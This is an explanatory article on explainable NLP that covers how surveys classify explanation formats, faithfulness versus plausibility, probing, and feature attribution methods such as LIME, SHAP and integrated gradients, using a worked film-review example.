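# Human-centred explainable NLP: how surveys classify explanation methods by format and purpose

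## What an explanation of a language model is

Natural language processing (NLP) covers software that handles human language. Explainable NLP is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make such software understandable to people. An NLP model can be anything from a small program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative to a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind today's chatbots. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) searched a decade of research across several fields and kept about 2,000 papers relevant to explaining such models. Surveys have tried to organize this literature by the form an explanation takes and the question it answers. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021) did so for 218 papers.

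### Why the decisions are hard to read

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses the example of a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive or negative in tone. The classifier is given the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The correct label is negative, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.18 and so predicts positive. A human reader can see that "but" signals a contrast and "unfulfilling" makes the review negative. Why did the model label it positive?

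The answer would be easy to find for a very simple model, such as a linear classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Anyone could look up how much "handsome" counted for and how much "unfulfilling" counted against. Neural networks, which underlie nearly all current NLP models, have no fixed weight for each word. They turn the words into long rows of numbers and pass these through many layers of arithmetic. Modern language models have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) concludes that the path from input to output can become too complicated for people to understand.

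Inspecting a model's parts one at a time is of limited help. A single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). One proposed reason, still a hypothesis for LLMs, is superposition, in which the model encodes more features than its internal representation has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

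Madsen and colleagues note that printing all of a model's weights would count as an explanation of the whole model, but at the lowest possible level of abstraction. Liao and Varshney (2021) add in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that full transparency does not guarantee that people can make sense of the information. An explanation therefore has to select a few causes, and which ones it should select depends on who is asking.

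### Who wants an explanation

Developers want to find and fix faults. If the classifier relies too heavily on the word "handsome", they might add more mixed reviews to its training data. Professionals who use a model in their work, such as a physician with a diagnostic aid, have to decide whether to trust a particular output. Regulators check whether a system discriminates or breaks other rules. Calderon and Reichart add scientists, who study a model to learn about the people whose language it processes. They cite researchers who interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts.

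Explanations are also for people affected by decisions that a system helps to make. These people tend to be AI novices, as *Information That Matters* (2024) notes, and they need explanations that fit what they know. In Europe they also have some legal right to an explanation. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The case did not involve a language model, but the ruling concerns automated decisions about people generally. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how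 far different data would have changed the result.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The rules for those systems apply from 2 December 2027, as listed in the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 86 does not specify what a clear and meaningful explanation looks like.

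### Five explanations of one mistake

An explanation could take any of the following forms. These explanations of the misread review are invented and assume that the classifier puts too much weight on the word "handsome".

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | **handsome** but unfulfilling suspense drama |
| Rule | If a review contains "handsome", the model labels it positive. |
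| Concept | The idea of visual beauty pushed the model towards positive more than the idea of disappointment pushed it towards negative. |
| Sentence | "The review is positive because it praises how the film looks." |
| Counterfactual | If the review had read "drab but unfulfilling suspense drama", the model would have labelled it negative. |

Madsen and colleagues warn that the illustrations in their survey are made up and optimistic. In practice, they say, methods give accurate and highly useful explanations of individual predictions only for some inputs.

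### Method, format and purpose

Several different procedures could have produced the highlighted words in the table. One widely used procedure, LIME, makes many altered copies of the review, for instance by masking words, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses the weights as the scores for the words. Another procedure computes the gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if the numbers representing each word changed very slightly. The two procedures may give different words the highest score, but both results are shown as a sentence with some words in colour. The coloured sentence is called the explanation format, and the procedure used to produce it is called the explanation method.

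The output of one method can also appear in several formats. SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the words, yields a list of scores. A designer can show them as colours or a bar chart, or have an LLM turn them into a sentence. For Calderon and Reichart, computing the SHAP values is only a method, and an explanation begins when somebody presents the values with guidance on how to read them. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanation evidence from explanation communication, and cites studies in which explanations that did not suit their readers led to misplaced reliance even though the evidence was technically correct. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues caution that an LLM may leave things out or invent causes when it puts such scores into prose.

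An explanation's purpose is defined by the question it should answer and who is asking. Suppose a cinema manager uses the classifier to count favourable reviews. The manager wants to know whether to trust the label on this review. The developer wants to know what to fix, and the critic who wrote the review may want to know what wording would have led to the right label. Highlighted words give the developer a starting point, but the critic needs a counterfactual. One person's purpose can also change over time. Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasons for one patient's score. Purpose also affects how precise an explanation must be. Approximate rules are often enough for someone who only wants to predict what a model will do next, but diagnosing a fault exactly may require a chain of causes.

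Published classifications often mix method, format and purpose. Calderon and Reichart's list of seven "paradigms" includes both natural language explanations, which are a format, and probing, a method in which researchers train a second classifier on a model's internal states to find out what information they hold. The word "counterfactual" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the altered review that a reader looks at or the "what if" question that the review answers.

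### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. Highlighting "handsome" in this review is a local explanation. The rule in the table is global because it applies to every review containing that word, so checking it requires a collection of reviews. The format does not always determine the scope. A single counterfactual is local, for example, but Calderon and Reichart describe how researchers can get a global measure by averaging the effects of such changes over a dataset, with some adjustments.

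They also match an explanation's scope to its audience. Customers and physicians need local explanations because they care about the decision in front of them, while scientists and business leaders generally look for broader patterns. Madsen and colleagues see drawbacks in both kinds. Local explanations supply only anecdotal evidence. One highlighted review, for example, cannot show the developer whether the model regularly gives weight to "handsome" or did so only in that review. Global explanations can be so abstract that it is unclear what they explain.

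Some authors use different words for the two aims. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "interpretability" for how LLMs operate in general and "explainability" for why they produce a specific output. Much of the NLP literature uses the two words as synonyms.

### After the prediction or as part of it

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step after the prediction. The classifier outputs 0.82, and a method such as LIME then identifies which words drove that score. A self-explaining model produces the explanation as part of predicting, which many authors call "intrinsic". For example, a review classifier could first rate a film's looks, plot and acting, then combine those ratings in a simple formula. For the suspense drama, a reader would see that a high rating for looks outweighed a low one for plot. Calderon and Reichart call such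 designs concept bottleneck models and note that an opaque neural network still produces the ratings. The reader would not know how the network arrived at the rating for looks.

Post-hoc methods cannot make a model's predictions worse, and investigators can apply them to a model already in use after something has gone wrong. Critics object that these methods can give false explanations, and doubt that we should expect good explanations of a model that wasn't designed to be explained. Self-explaining models can also give false explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives to different words as it processes a text. Many researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in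 explanation until several studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such checks test for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose that the classifier's training data contained many well-liked dramas, and that the word "drama" contributed most to its prediction. An explanation that highlights "handsome" would then be plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting "drama" would be faithful, but many readers would find the explanation unconvincing because "drama" is not a word of praise.

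Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The judge cannot detect the problem by looking at the explanation, because anyone able to tell whether it matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

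Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without it does not show whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, so they do better at their task, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached its output.

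Researchers have to test faithfulness on the model itself. If "handsome" drove the prediction, deleting it should lower the 0.82. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some such test, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

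Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the same two definitions to LLMs that explain their own answers. They cite studies in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They also object that the usual measures of plausibility tend to ignore who is judging. For example, a layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms even though a doctor would notice that its reasoning is faulty.

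### What "human-centred" means

Shen and Huang point out that an explanation can be faithful or plausible and still be useless, or even harmful, to the person who gets it. Human-centred research starts from what people need to know and checks whether they learn it. Liao and Varshney base this approach on the view that explainability lies in how a person receives an explanation, so examining the model alone cannot establish it. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) contrasts this approach with an algorithm-centred one, and describes a push to produce and evaluate explanations with their intended users, in the setting where the explanations will be used.

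With the film classifier, a human-centred team would begin by talking to the cinema manager, who might want to know what kinds of review the model tends to get wrong. One highlighted sentence is a poor answer, and a rule about praise followed by "but" might be a better one. The team would then have to check whether the rule had taught the manager anything. It could show the manager new reviews, such as "gorgeous but hollow thriller", and ask which label the model will give them. Madsen and colleagues list this kind of test, in which people predict a model's behaviour on new data, among the common ways to judge whether explanations are useful to humans. If the manager guesses no better than before, the explanation has failed in its purpose, even if it is faithful.

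## How the survey of 218 papers tagged explanation formats

Shen and Huang wanted to know whether the explanations that NLP researchers produce can answer users' questions, so they needed an inventory of those explanations. They presented one in 2021 at a workshop on human-centred explainable AI, part of CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers.

### Collecting the papers

They searched leading venues by keyword for papers from 2015 to 2020, then looked through the papers that these cited. According to the project's website, a paper counted as an NLP explanation study if it met any one of these conditions:

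- The researchers set out to explain or analyse NLP models, tasks or datasets.
- They tried to make NLP models, tasks or datasets more explainable.
- The explanations are in natural language.

The survey's criteria are broad enough that they could include a paper that analyses a dataset without explaining any model, such as one that counts the most common words in negative film reviews. The 218 papers therefore do not all try to explain a model, and the percentages below are not shares of papers that do.

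The natural-language condition is also odd because it admits papers based on their explanation format. Taken literally, it would include a paper that explains an image classifier in sentences. No similar condition admits papers for using rules or graphs, so the count may somewhat overstate how common free-text explanations are.

Following citations helps to find papers that a keyword search misses, such as those that use the term "rationales" instead of "explanations". But this method was less likely to find formats that were new in 2020, because hardly any later papers in the collection period could have cited a study from late 2020, compared with four years of papers for a study from 2016. The collection also ends before chatbots built on LLMs came into wide use.

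### From tags to weights

Shen and Huang started with four formats and added new ones as they read, ending with twelve. Letting the list grow avoids forcing an unfamiliar explanation into a category chosen in advance. But annotators then have to recheck the earliest papers, which they tagged before the later categories existed.

A paper can use more than one format. It might highlight the words that mattered and also give a reason in a sentence. If such a paper counted once under each format, papers with many formats would have more say in the totals than papers with one. Shen and Huang instead give every paper one vote and split it equally among its formats. With *n* for the number of formats in a paper, the formula is:

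weight of a format = (1/218) × (sum of 1/*n* over all papers that use the format)

In a collection of only three papers, Paper A might highlight words, Paper B might highlight words and add a sentence, and Paper C might highlight words, state a rule and show a training example. The total number of format tags would then be divided by 3 instead of 218.

| | Feature attribution | Free text | Rule | Example |
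|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper C | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 11/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight | 61.1% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

All three papers highlight words, yet feature attribution has a weight of only 61.1%. A format's weight is lower than the share of papers that use it, unless all of those papers use no other format. Splitting a paper's weight equally among its formats is also a convention. If paper C spent twenty pages on highlighting and one paragraph on the rule, each would still get a third of the paper's weight.

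### The twelve formats

Here is the full distribution. The last column converts each weight back into a number of votes out of 218.

| Format | What the reader gets | Weight | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each part of the input, often as highlighting | 43.99% | 95.9 |
| Tuple/graph | Linked items that show the steps or relations behind an answer | 10.15% | 22.1 |
| Concept/sense | Human-understandable ideas or word meanings that describe the model's behaviour or internal states | 9.72% | 21.2 |
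| Rule/grammar | A condition or pattern under which the model gives a certain output | 9.61% | 21.0 |
| Probing | A measure of how well a second classifier can read some property from the model's internal states | 7.79% | 17.0 |
| Free text | A reason in ordinary sentences | 7.09% | 15.5 |
| Example | Other texts that help to account for the output, such as training examples | 3.86% | 8.4 |
| Projection space | A map on which each point is a word or text as the model represents it | 3.82% | 8.3 |
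| Confidence score | A number for how sure the model is of its output | 1.18% | 2.6 |
| Word cloud | A cluster of words whose sizes reflect their importance | 1.16% | 2.5 |
| Trigger | A word or phrase that pushes the model towards a certain output | 0.93% | 2.0 |
| Image | A picture that serves as the explanation or part of it | 0.70% | 1.5 |

Feature attribution has more than four times the weight of any other format. Each paper adds at most 1 to a format's weight, so at least 96 of the 218 papers used feature attribution.

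Feature attribution's lead is much more secure than the order of the formats below it. A paper tagged with a single format adds 0.46 percentage points to that format's share, and tuples and graphs lead rules by only 0.54 points. If a second reader moved one such paper from tuples and graphs to rules, rules would come out ahead. That reader would have to move 37 from feature attribution to tuples and graphs to reverse the order of those two. Confidence scores, word clouds, triggers and images together have fewer than nine votes, too few to say much about any of them.

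### Probing

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a sentiment model. Researchers feed it texts, record the numbers inside it, and train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict each word's part of speech from those numbers. If the probe does well, researchers commonly conclude that the model has learned something about nouns and adjectives, although nobody trained it to label them.

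Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, and the answer depends on the comparison. Several studies trained probes on a randomized version of the model and found that the probes could still extract a good deal of information. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, instead replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing. They called the gap between a probe's scores on the real and random labels selectivity. A probe that got 88% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones would have a selectivity of only 8 points, and most of its success might be memorization. Simple linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity.

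More recent work suggests that even a linear probe can mislead. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that each came from a point on a square, so two coordinates fully described each input. They passed these inputs through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 features wide, a linear probe recovered the two coordinates almost perfectly. Their other experiments concern vision models, but the mathematical argument applies to any rich enough set of features. With enough random features, a linear probe can read out almost any smoothly varying quantity.

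A model may also hold information that it never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. To find out whether a model relies on a property, researchers need to intervene, such as by changing the model's internal states and observing the effect on its prediction.

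Even so, probing has stayed popular. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists studies that used linear probes on language models to read off sentence structure, the truth of statements and coordinates in space and time. It also notes that results depend on technical choices, such as how researchers divide the data between training and testing. A developer who knows these pitfalls can learn something from a probe, but it would not tell the cinema manager from the earlier example why the model misread one review.

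### Examples and projections

An example explanation shows the reader other texts, often from the model's training data. For the misread suspense drama, one such text could be a favourable review of a "handsome" costume drama. The reader can judge whether the model learned the wrong pattern from it.

It is difficult to find which training texts influenced an output. The classical method, influence functions, estimates how the output would change if a given text had been missing from the training data. The calculation requires the inverse of a Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of the model's parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need a billion billion entries. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model too large for this, and instead retrieves the training passages whose representations most resemble that of the output. A passage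 can resemble an output without having shaped it, and the paper presents the retrieved passages as a stand-in for influence, without claiming that the result is faithful or causal.

Building the examples into the prediction avoids the guesswork. Calderon and Reichart describe networks that replace the last step of classification with a comparison to the nearest training examples. The reader then sees the examples that produced the label, although the network that determines which examples are "near" is still just as opaque.

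*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method of estimating influence supports their desired claim about the data, even after other methods had given negative results. It advises caution about relying on one type of method.

A model represents each word or text as a long list of numbers. A projection reduces that list to two or three numbers, so researchers can plot the words or texts as points and see which ones the model treats as similar. On a map of film reviews, the review of the suspense drama might appear among the favourable ones.

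The amount of information lost in a two-dimensional map varies enormously. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the two directions of greatest variation held 99.57% of the variance in a trained network, so a flat picture lost almost nothing. In an untrained network of the same design, they held about 25%, and the picture folded the original square onto itself, so points from different parts of the square could land in the same place. The trained network was close to a best case because its inputs varied in only two ways and the researchers had trained it with a penalty on large weights. Language varies in far more ways, so two reviews that sit side by side on a map may be far apart in the model, and readers cannot tell from the map alone.

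### Problems with the categories

Most of the twelve names describe what a reader sees, such as a graph, a sentence or a word cloud, but probing is a method. The reader of a probing study typically sees an accuracy figure, and Calderon and Reichart, who classify presentation separately from method, place probing under "scores". A scheme based only on format would have no probing category. Comparing the 7.79% for probing with the 7.09% for free text therefore means comparing a method with a form of presentation.

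Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers that classify explanation methods and found that some sort them by how they work, some by their results, and some by a mixture. Different papers classify LIME as a surrogate model, as simplification and as feature importance. All of these labels are defensible, since LIME fits a simple model as a surrogate for the original and uses its weights as scores for the words. Speith criticises many taxonomies for implying that each method can belong in only one category. This criticism doesn't apply to Shen and Huang, who allow a paper several tags.

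Tagging each aspect separately would solve more of the problem. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, codes the type of explanation and the type of method as two of six dimensions. With such a scheme, readers could count how often researchers present gradients as highlighted words or surrogate models as rules, which they can't do with Shen and Huang's tags.

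The list also has no entry for counterfactuals. An altered review that would have received the other label could count as an example, and a sentence that describes the alteration could count as free text. Speith found the same uncertainty in other taxonomies, where counterfactuals are a "local explanation" in one and an "example-based explanation" in another. The omission matters because Shen and Huang compared the formats with user questions, and their main conclusion was that most formats cannot explain why a model did not choose a similar alternative. Their distribution does not show how many papers tried to.

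Borderline cases like this call for two people to tag the same papers independently and compare results. Shen and Huang do not report how often annotators agreed. Readers can reasonably disagree about a tag. For example, a model may pick out a span of the input as the reason for its answer. The reader then sees highlighted words, which look like feature attribution, but Calderon and Reichart, who checked a sample of their own tags, classify such spans as natural language explanations. Such disagreements would have to affect dozens of papers to threaten feature attribution's lead, but they could easily change the order of the formats in the middle of the table.

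Even if every tag were correct, the percentages would measure only what researchers wrote about. The formula counts a paper that proposes a format the same as one that criticizes it, and ignores whether anybody outside the laboratory used the explanation. Calderon and Reichart found that researchers outside NLP often choose LIME and SHAP, which they attribute largely to familiarity and convenient software. The figures of 43.99% for highlighted words and 3.86% for examples therefore don't show how well either format works. Highlighting also takes little work to produce from scores that a method already supplies, which may partly explain its popularity.

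### What the public annotations record

Shen and Huang put their annotations on a public website, with each paper's title, year, venue and explanation form. Readers can look up a tag they doubt, or count the formats again by year or venue. Shen and Huang also invite readers to email papers that the collection missed. The public annotations partly make up for the missing agreement check, because an outsider could tag a sample of the papers independently and compare the results.

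The annotations have no field for an explanation's purpose. Shen and Huang inferred it afterwards by comparing the formats with the XAI Question Bank, a list of 43 user questions from *Questioning the AI* (2020). That study also links explanations to questions, but it does so by an explanation's general mechanism, regardless of whether the result appears as text or as a picture. One mechanism can serve several questions. For instance, a decision tree that approximates the whole model can help with "how", "why", "why not" and "what if".

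Inferring purpose from format is harder still, and hardest for free text, because sentences that answer different questions would carry the same tag. For example, "The review is positive because it praises how the film looks" answers a "why" question, while "With 'drab' in place of 'handsome', the label would have been negative" answers a "what if" question.

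## Feature attribution: scoring the words of the input

Feature attribution, which had a weight of 43.99% in Shen and Huang's survey, scores each word of a text for its influence on the prediction. In most versions, the score is positive if the word pushed the model towards its output and negative if it pushed the model away from it. According to Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, all attribution methods assume that the more important a word is, the more the output should change when that word is removed or altered. The methods differ in how they estimate that change.

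### Removing words

The simplest method deletes a word, runs the model again and compares the outputs. The probabilities below are invented for the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The words "but", "suspense" and "drama" stay in every version.

| Which of the two words remain | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "handsome" | 0.90 |
| "unfulfilling" | 0.30 |
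| Both | 0.82 |

Deleting "handsome" from the full review lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.30, so the word scores +0.52. Deleting "unfulfilling" raises it to 0.90, for a score of −0.08. These scores add up to 0.44, but the two words together raise the probability by only 0.32. The totals differ because the effect of each word depends on the other. "Unfulfilling" lowers the probability by 0.20 when "handsome" is absent and by only 0.08 when it is present.

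Deleting one word at a time can also miss a cause. If a film review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone is enough for a positive label, deleting one leaves the label positive, so both words score about zero.

### LIME

LIME gets around this by fitting its linear model to copies of the text that each have a random set of words missing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original, and limit the linear model to a small number of words. The fitting step looks for the word scores that minimize the sum, over all copies, of

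weight of the copy × (model's output − linear model's output)²

In the invented example, suppose we weight the full review 1, each version missing one word ½, and the version missing both words ¼. The best-fitting linear model then gives "handsome" a score of +0.48 and "unfulfilling" a score of −0.12. Other weights would give slightly different scores, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose theirs by rule of thumb.

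Because the copies are random, two runs on the same review can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. A linear model may also fit badly if the classifier behaves irregularly even for texts close to the original. Users can check for this by measuring the fit on the sampled copies.

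### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which replaces LIME's rule of thumb with a formula from game theory. Imagine adding the words to the review one by one, in random order, and crediting each word with the change in output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with word i) − v(S) ]

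Here *n* is the number of words, S is a set of words that does not include word *i*, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The sum runs over every such set.

Two words can come in only two orders, each with a weight of ½. "Handsome" adds 0.40 if it comes first (0.90 − 0.50) and 0.52 if it comes second (0.82 − 0.30), so its score is +0.46. "Unfulfilling" changes the output by −0.20 if it comes first and −0.08 if it comes second, so its score is −0.14. The two scores sum to 0.32, the difference between 0.82 and 0.50.

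Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one score per word, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing word must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes more. They also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights.

The drawback is that the number of versions of the text required grows quickly, from four for two words to more than a million for 20. SHAP software therefore works with samples or groups of words. Madsen and colleagues report that one variant, Partition SHAP, is supposed to need about the square of the number of features, which would be about 400 runs for 20 words.

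They also describe a weakness of both LIME and SHAP. Somebody can build a discriminatory model that behaves well on texts with missing words and badly on complete ones, and both methods would then make it look fair.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods score words without deleting them. One backward pass through the network gives a gradient for every number that represents a word, and researchers then reduce each word's gradients to a single score. A common choice is the Euclidean length of the word's row of gradients. That length is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish words that favoured the label from words that counted against it. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding number and adding up the results gives a score that can be positive or negative.

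A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. A classifier's output can flatten in the same way when it is nearly certain, so the word "handsome" could be the whole reason for its certainty and still get a score near zero.

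Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative input called the baseline and moves in a straight line to the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's output, *x* the input, *x*′ the baseline, and α the position along the line, from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. As with Shapley values, the scores for the whole input add up to F(*x*) − F(*x*′). Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 points are usually enough.

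Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have been changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

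### How the baseline changes the scores

Every score so far compares the review with a version in which something is absent, and somebody has to decide what absence means. Suppose the comparison text has "satisfying" in place of "unfulfilling" instead of a gap. Only two of the invented probabilities change. With "satisfying" but not "handsome" the probability is 0.85, and with both it is 0.97. The Shapley values are then quite different:

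| Scores for the same prediction | "handsome" | "unfulfilling" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | +0.52 | −0.08 |
| LIME, with the weights above | +0.48 | −0.12 |
| Shapley values, compared with a gap | +0.46 | −0.14 |
| Shapley values, compared with "satisfying" | +0.32 | −0.35 |

With the last baseline, "unfulfilling" becomes the most influential word. Both sets of Shapley values are correct, but one explains why the probability is 0.82 rather than 0.50, and the other why it is 0.82 rather than 0.85. A reader who sees only the colours cannot tell which difference is being explained.

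In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) chose a full sentence as the baseline for explaining FinBERT, a model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, while the baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. They attributed 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". This result is easy to interpret because the baseline is readable and nearly neutral.

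Integrated gradients often uses a baseline that is not readable text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all the numbers that represent the text to zero. They concede that this matches no valid text, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the symbol for a masked word, the symbol that pads short texts, and the average of all word representations. According to *FRInGe* (2026), the choice of baseline can produce qualitatively different explanations. The paper reviews attempts to reduce this problem by averaging over many baselines.

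It would be better to use a model trained on inputs with missing words. Guide Labs (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) trained its Steerling-8B model to fill in masked words, so its training included inputs with gaps. Only people who train their own model have this option.

### What the scores leave out

Word scores don't show how words combine. A different classifier could give 0.70 with "handsome" alone and 0.10 with "unfulfilling" alone, and otherwise agree with the invented table. Its Shapley values would still be +0.46 for "handsome" and −0.14 for "unfulfilling", even though "unfulfilling" lowers the probability by 0.40 when it is alone and raises it by 0.12 next to "handsome".

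The scores therefore don't reliably show what would change the decision. Deleting "unfulfilling" would raise the probability of "positive" to 0.90 with the original classifier and lower it to 0.70 with the other, but the highlighting looks identical in both cases. It also doesn't show what would happen if "drab" replaced "handsome". Some newer methods score combinations of words as well, which gives readers more numbers to read.

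Word scores also don't show why a model treats a word as it does. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Some of the highest-scoring words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. They could see the fault from the highlighted words, but they found its cause in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

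### The dispute over attention

Attention weights require no extra calculation because the model already computes them, and researchers can display them as highlighting. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that information also reaches the output by other routes, so attention weights are an incomplete explanation.

The argument began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They compared attention weights with gradient scores and found that the two did not necessarily correlate well. They then searched for very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. They argued that highlighting "brilliant" in a review does not explain the model's prediction if the model would predict the same thing with its attention on another word.

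In the same year, Serrano and Smith removed words in order of attention and counted how many removals it took to flip the model's decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarizes their finding that rankings combining attention with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone.

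In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered attention weights freely, as if the weights were independent of the network that computes them. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible, so attention could be an explanation even if other weights would have led to the same prediction.

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is. The alternative weights are not a serious problem for a reader who wants one reasonable account among several. But a developer who wants to know which words caused a mistake needs more than a reasonable account, and Serrano and Smith's experiment suggests that raw attention is not the best way to find those words. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers worried about the faithfulness of attention when gradients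 and similar methods already existed.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the original experiments mostly concerned classifiers, not models that generate text. Researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences of a legal case that received the most attention, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes. This is a sensible precaution whatever one thinks of the dispute.

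Another approach, rationale extraction, restricts the text the model predicts from. One part of the system selects a few phrases, and another predicts the label from those phrases alone. The reader then knows which words the second part used, but not how the first part chose them. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) lists this method alongside attention.

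### Faithfulness tests on language models

An LLM writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece needs its own attribution, whereas a classifier produces a single number. A 200-word answer to a 500-word prompt would need 100,000 scores, one for each pair of answer and prompt words. One way to handle this is to trace influence from the prompt through the model's reasoning steps to the answer, instead of linking the answer directly to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested this approach on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and it scored higher in all 40 faithfulness comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average.

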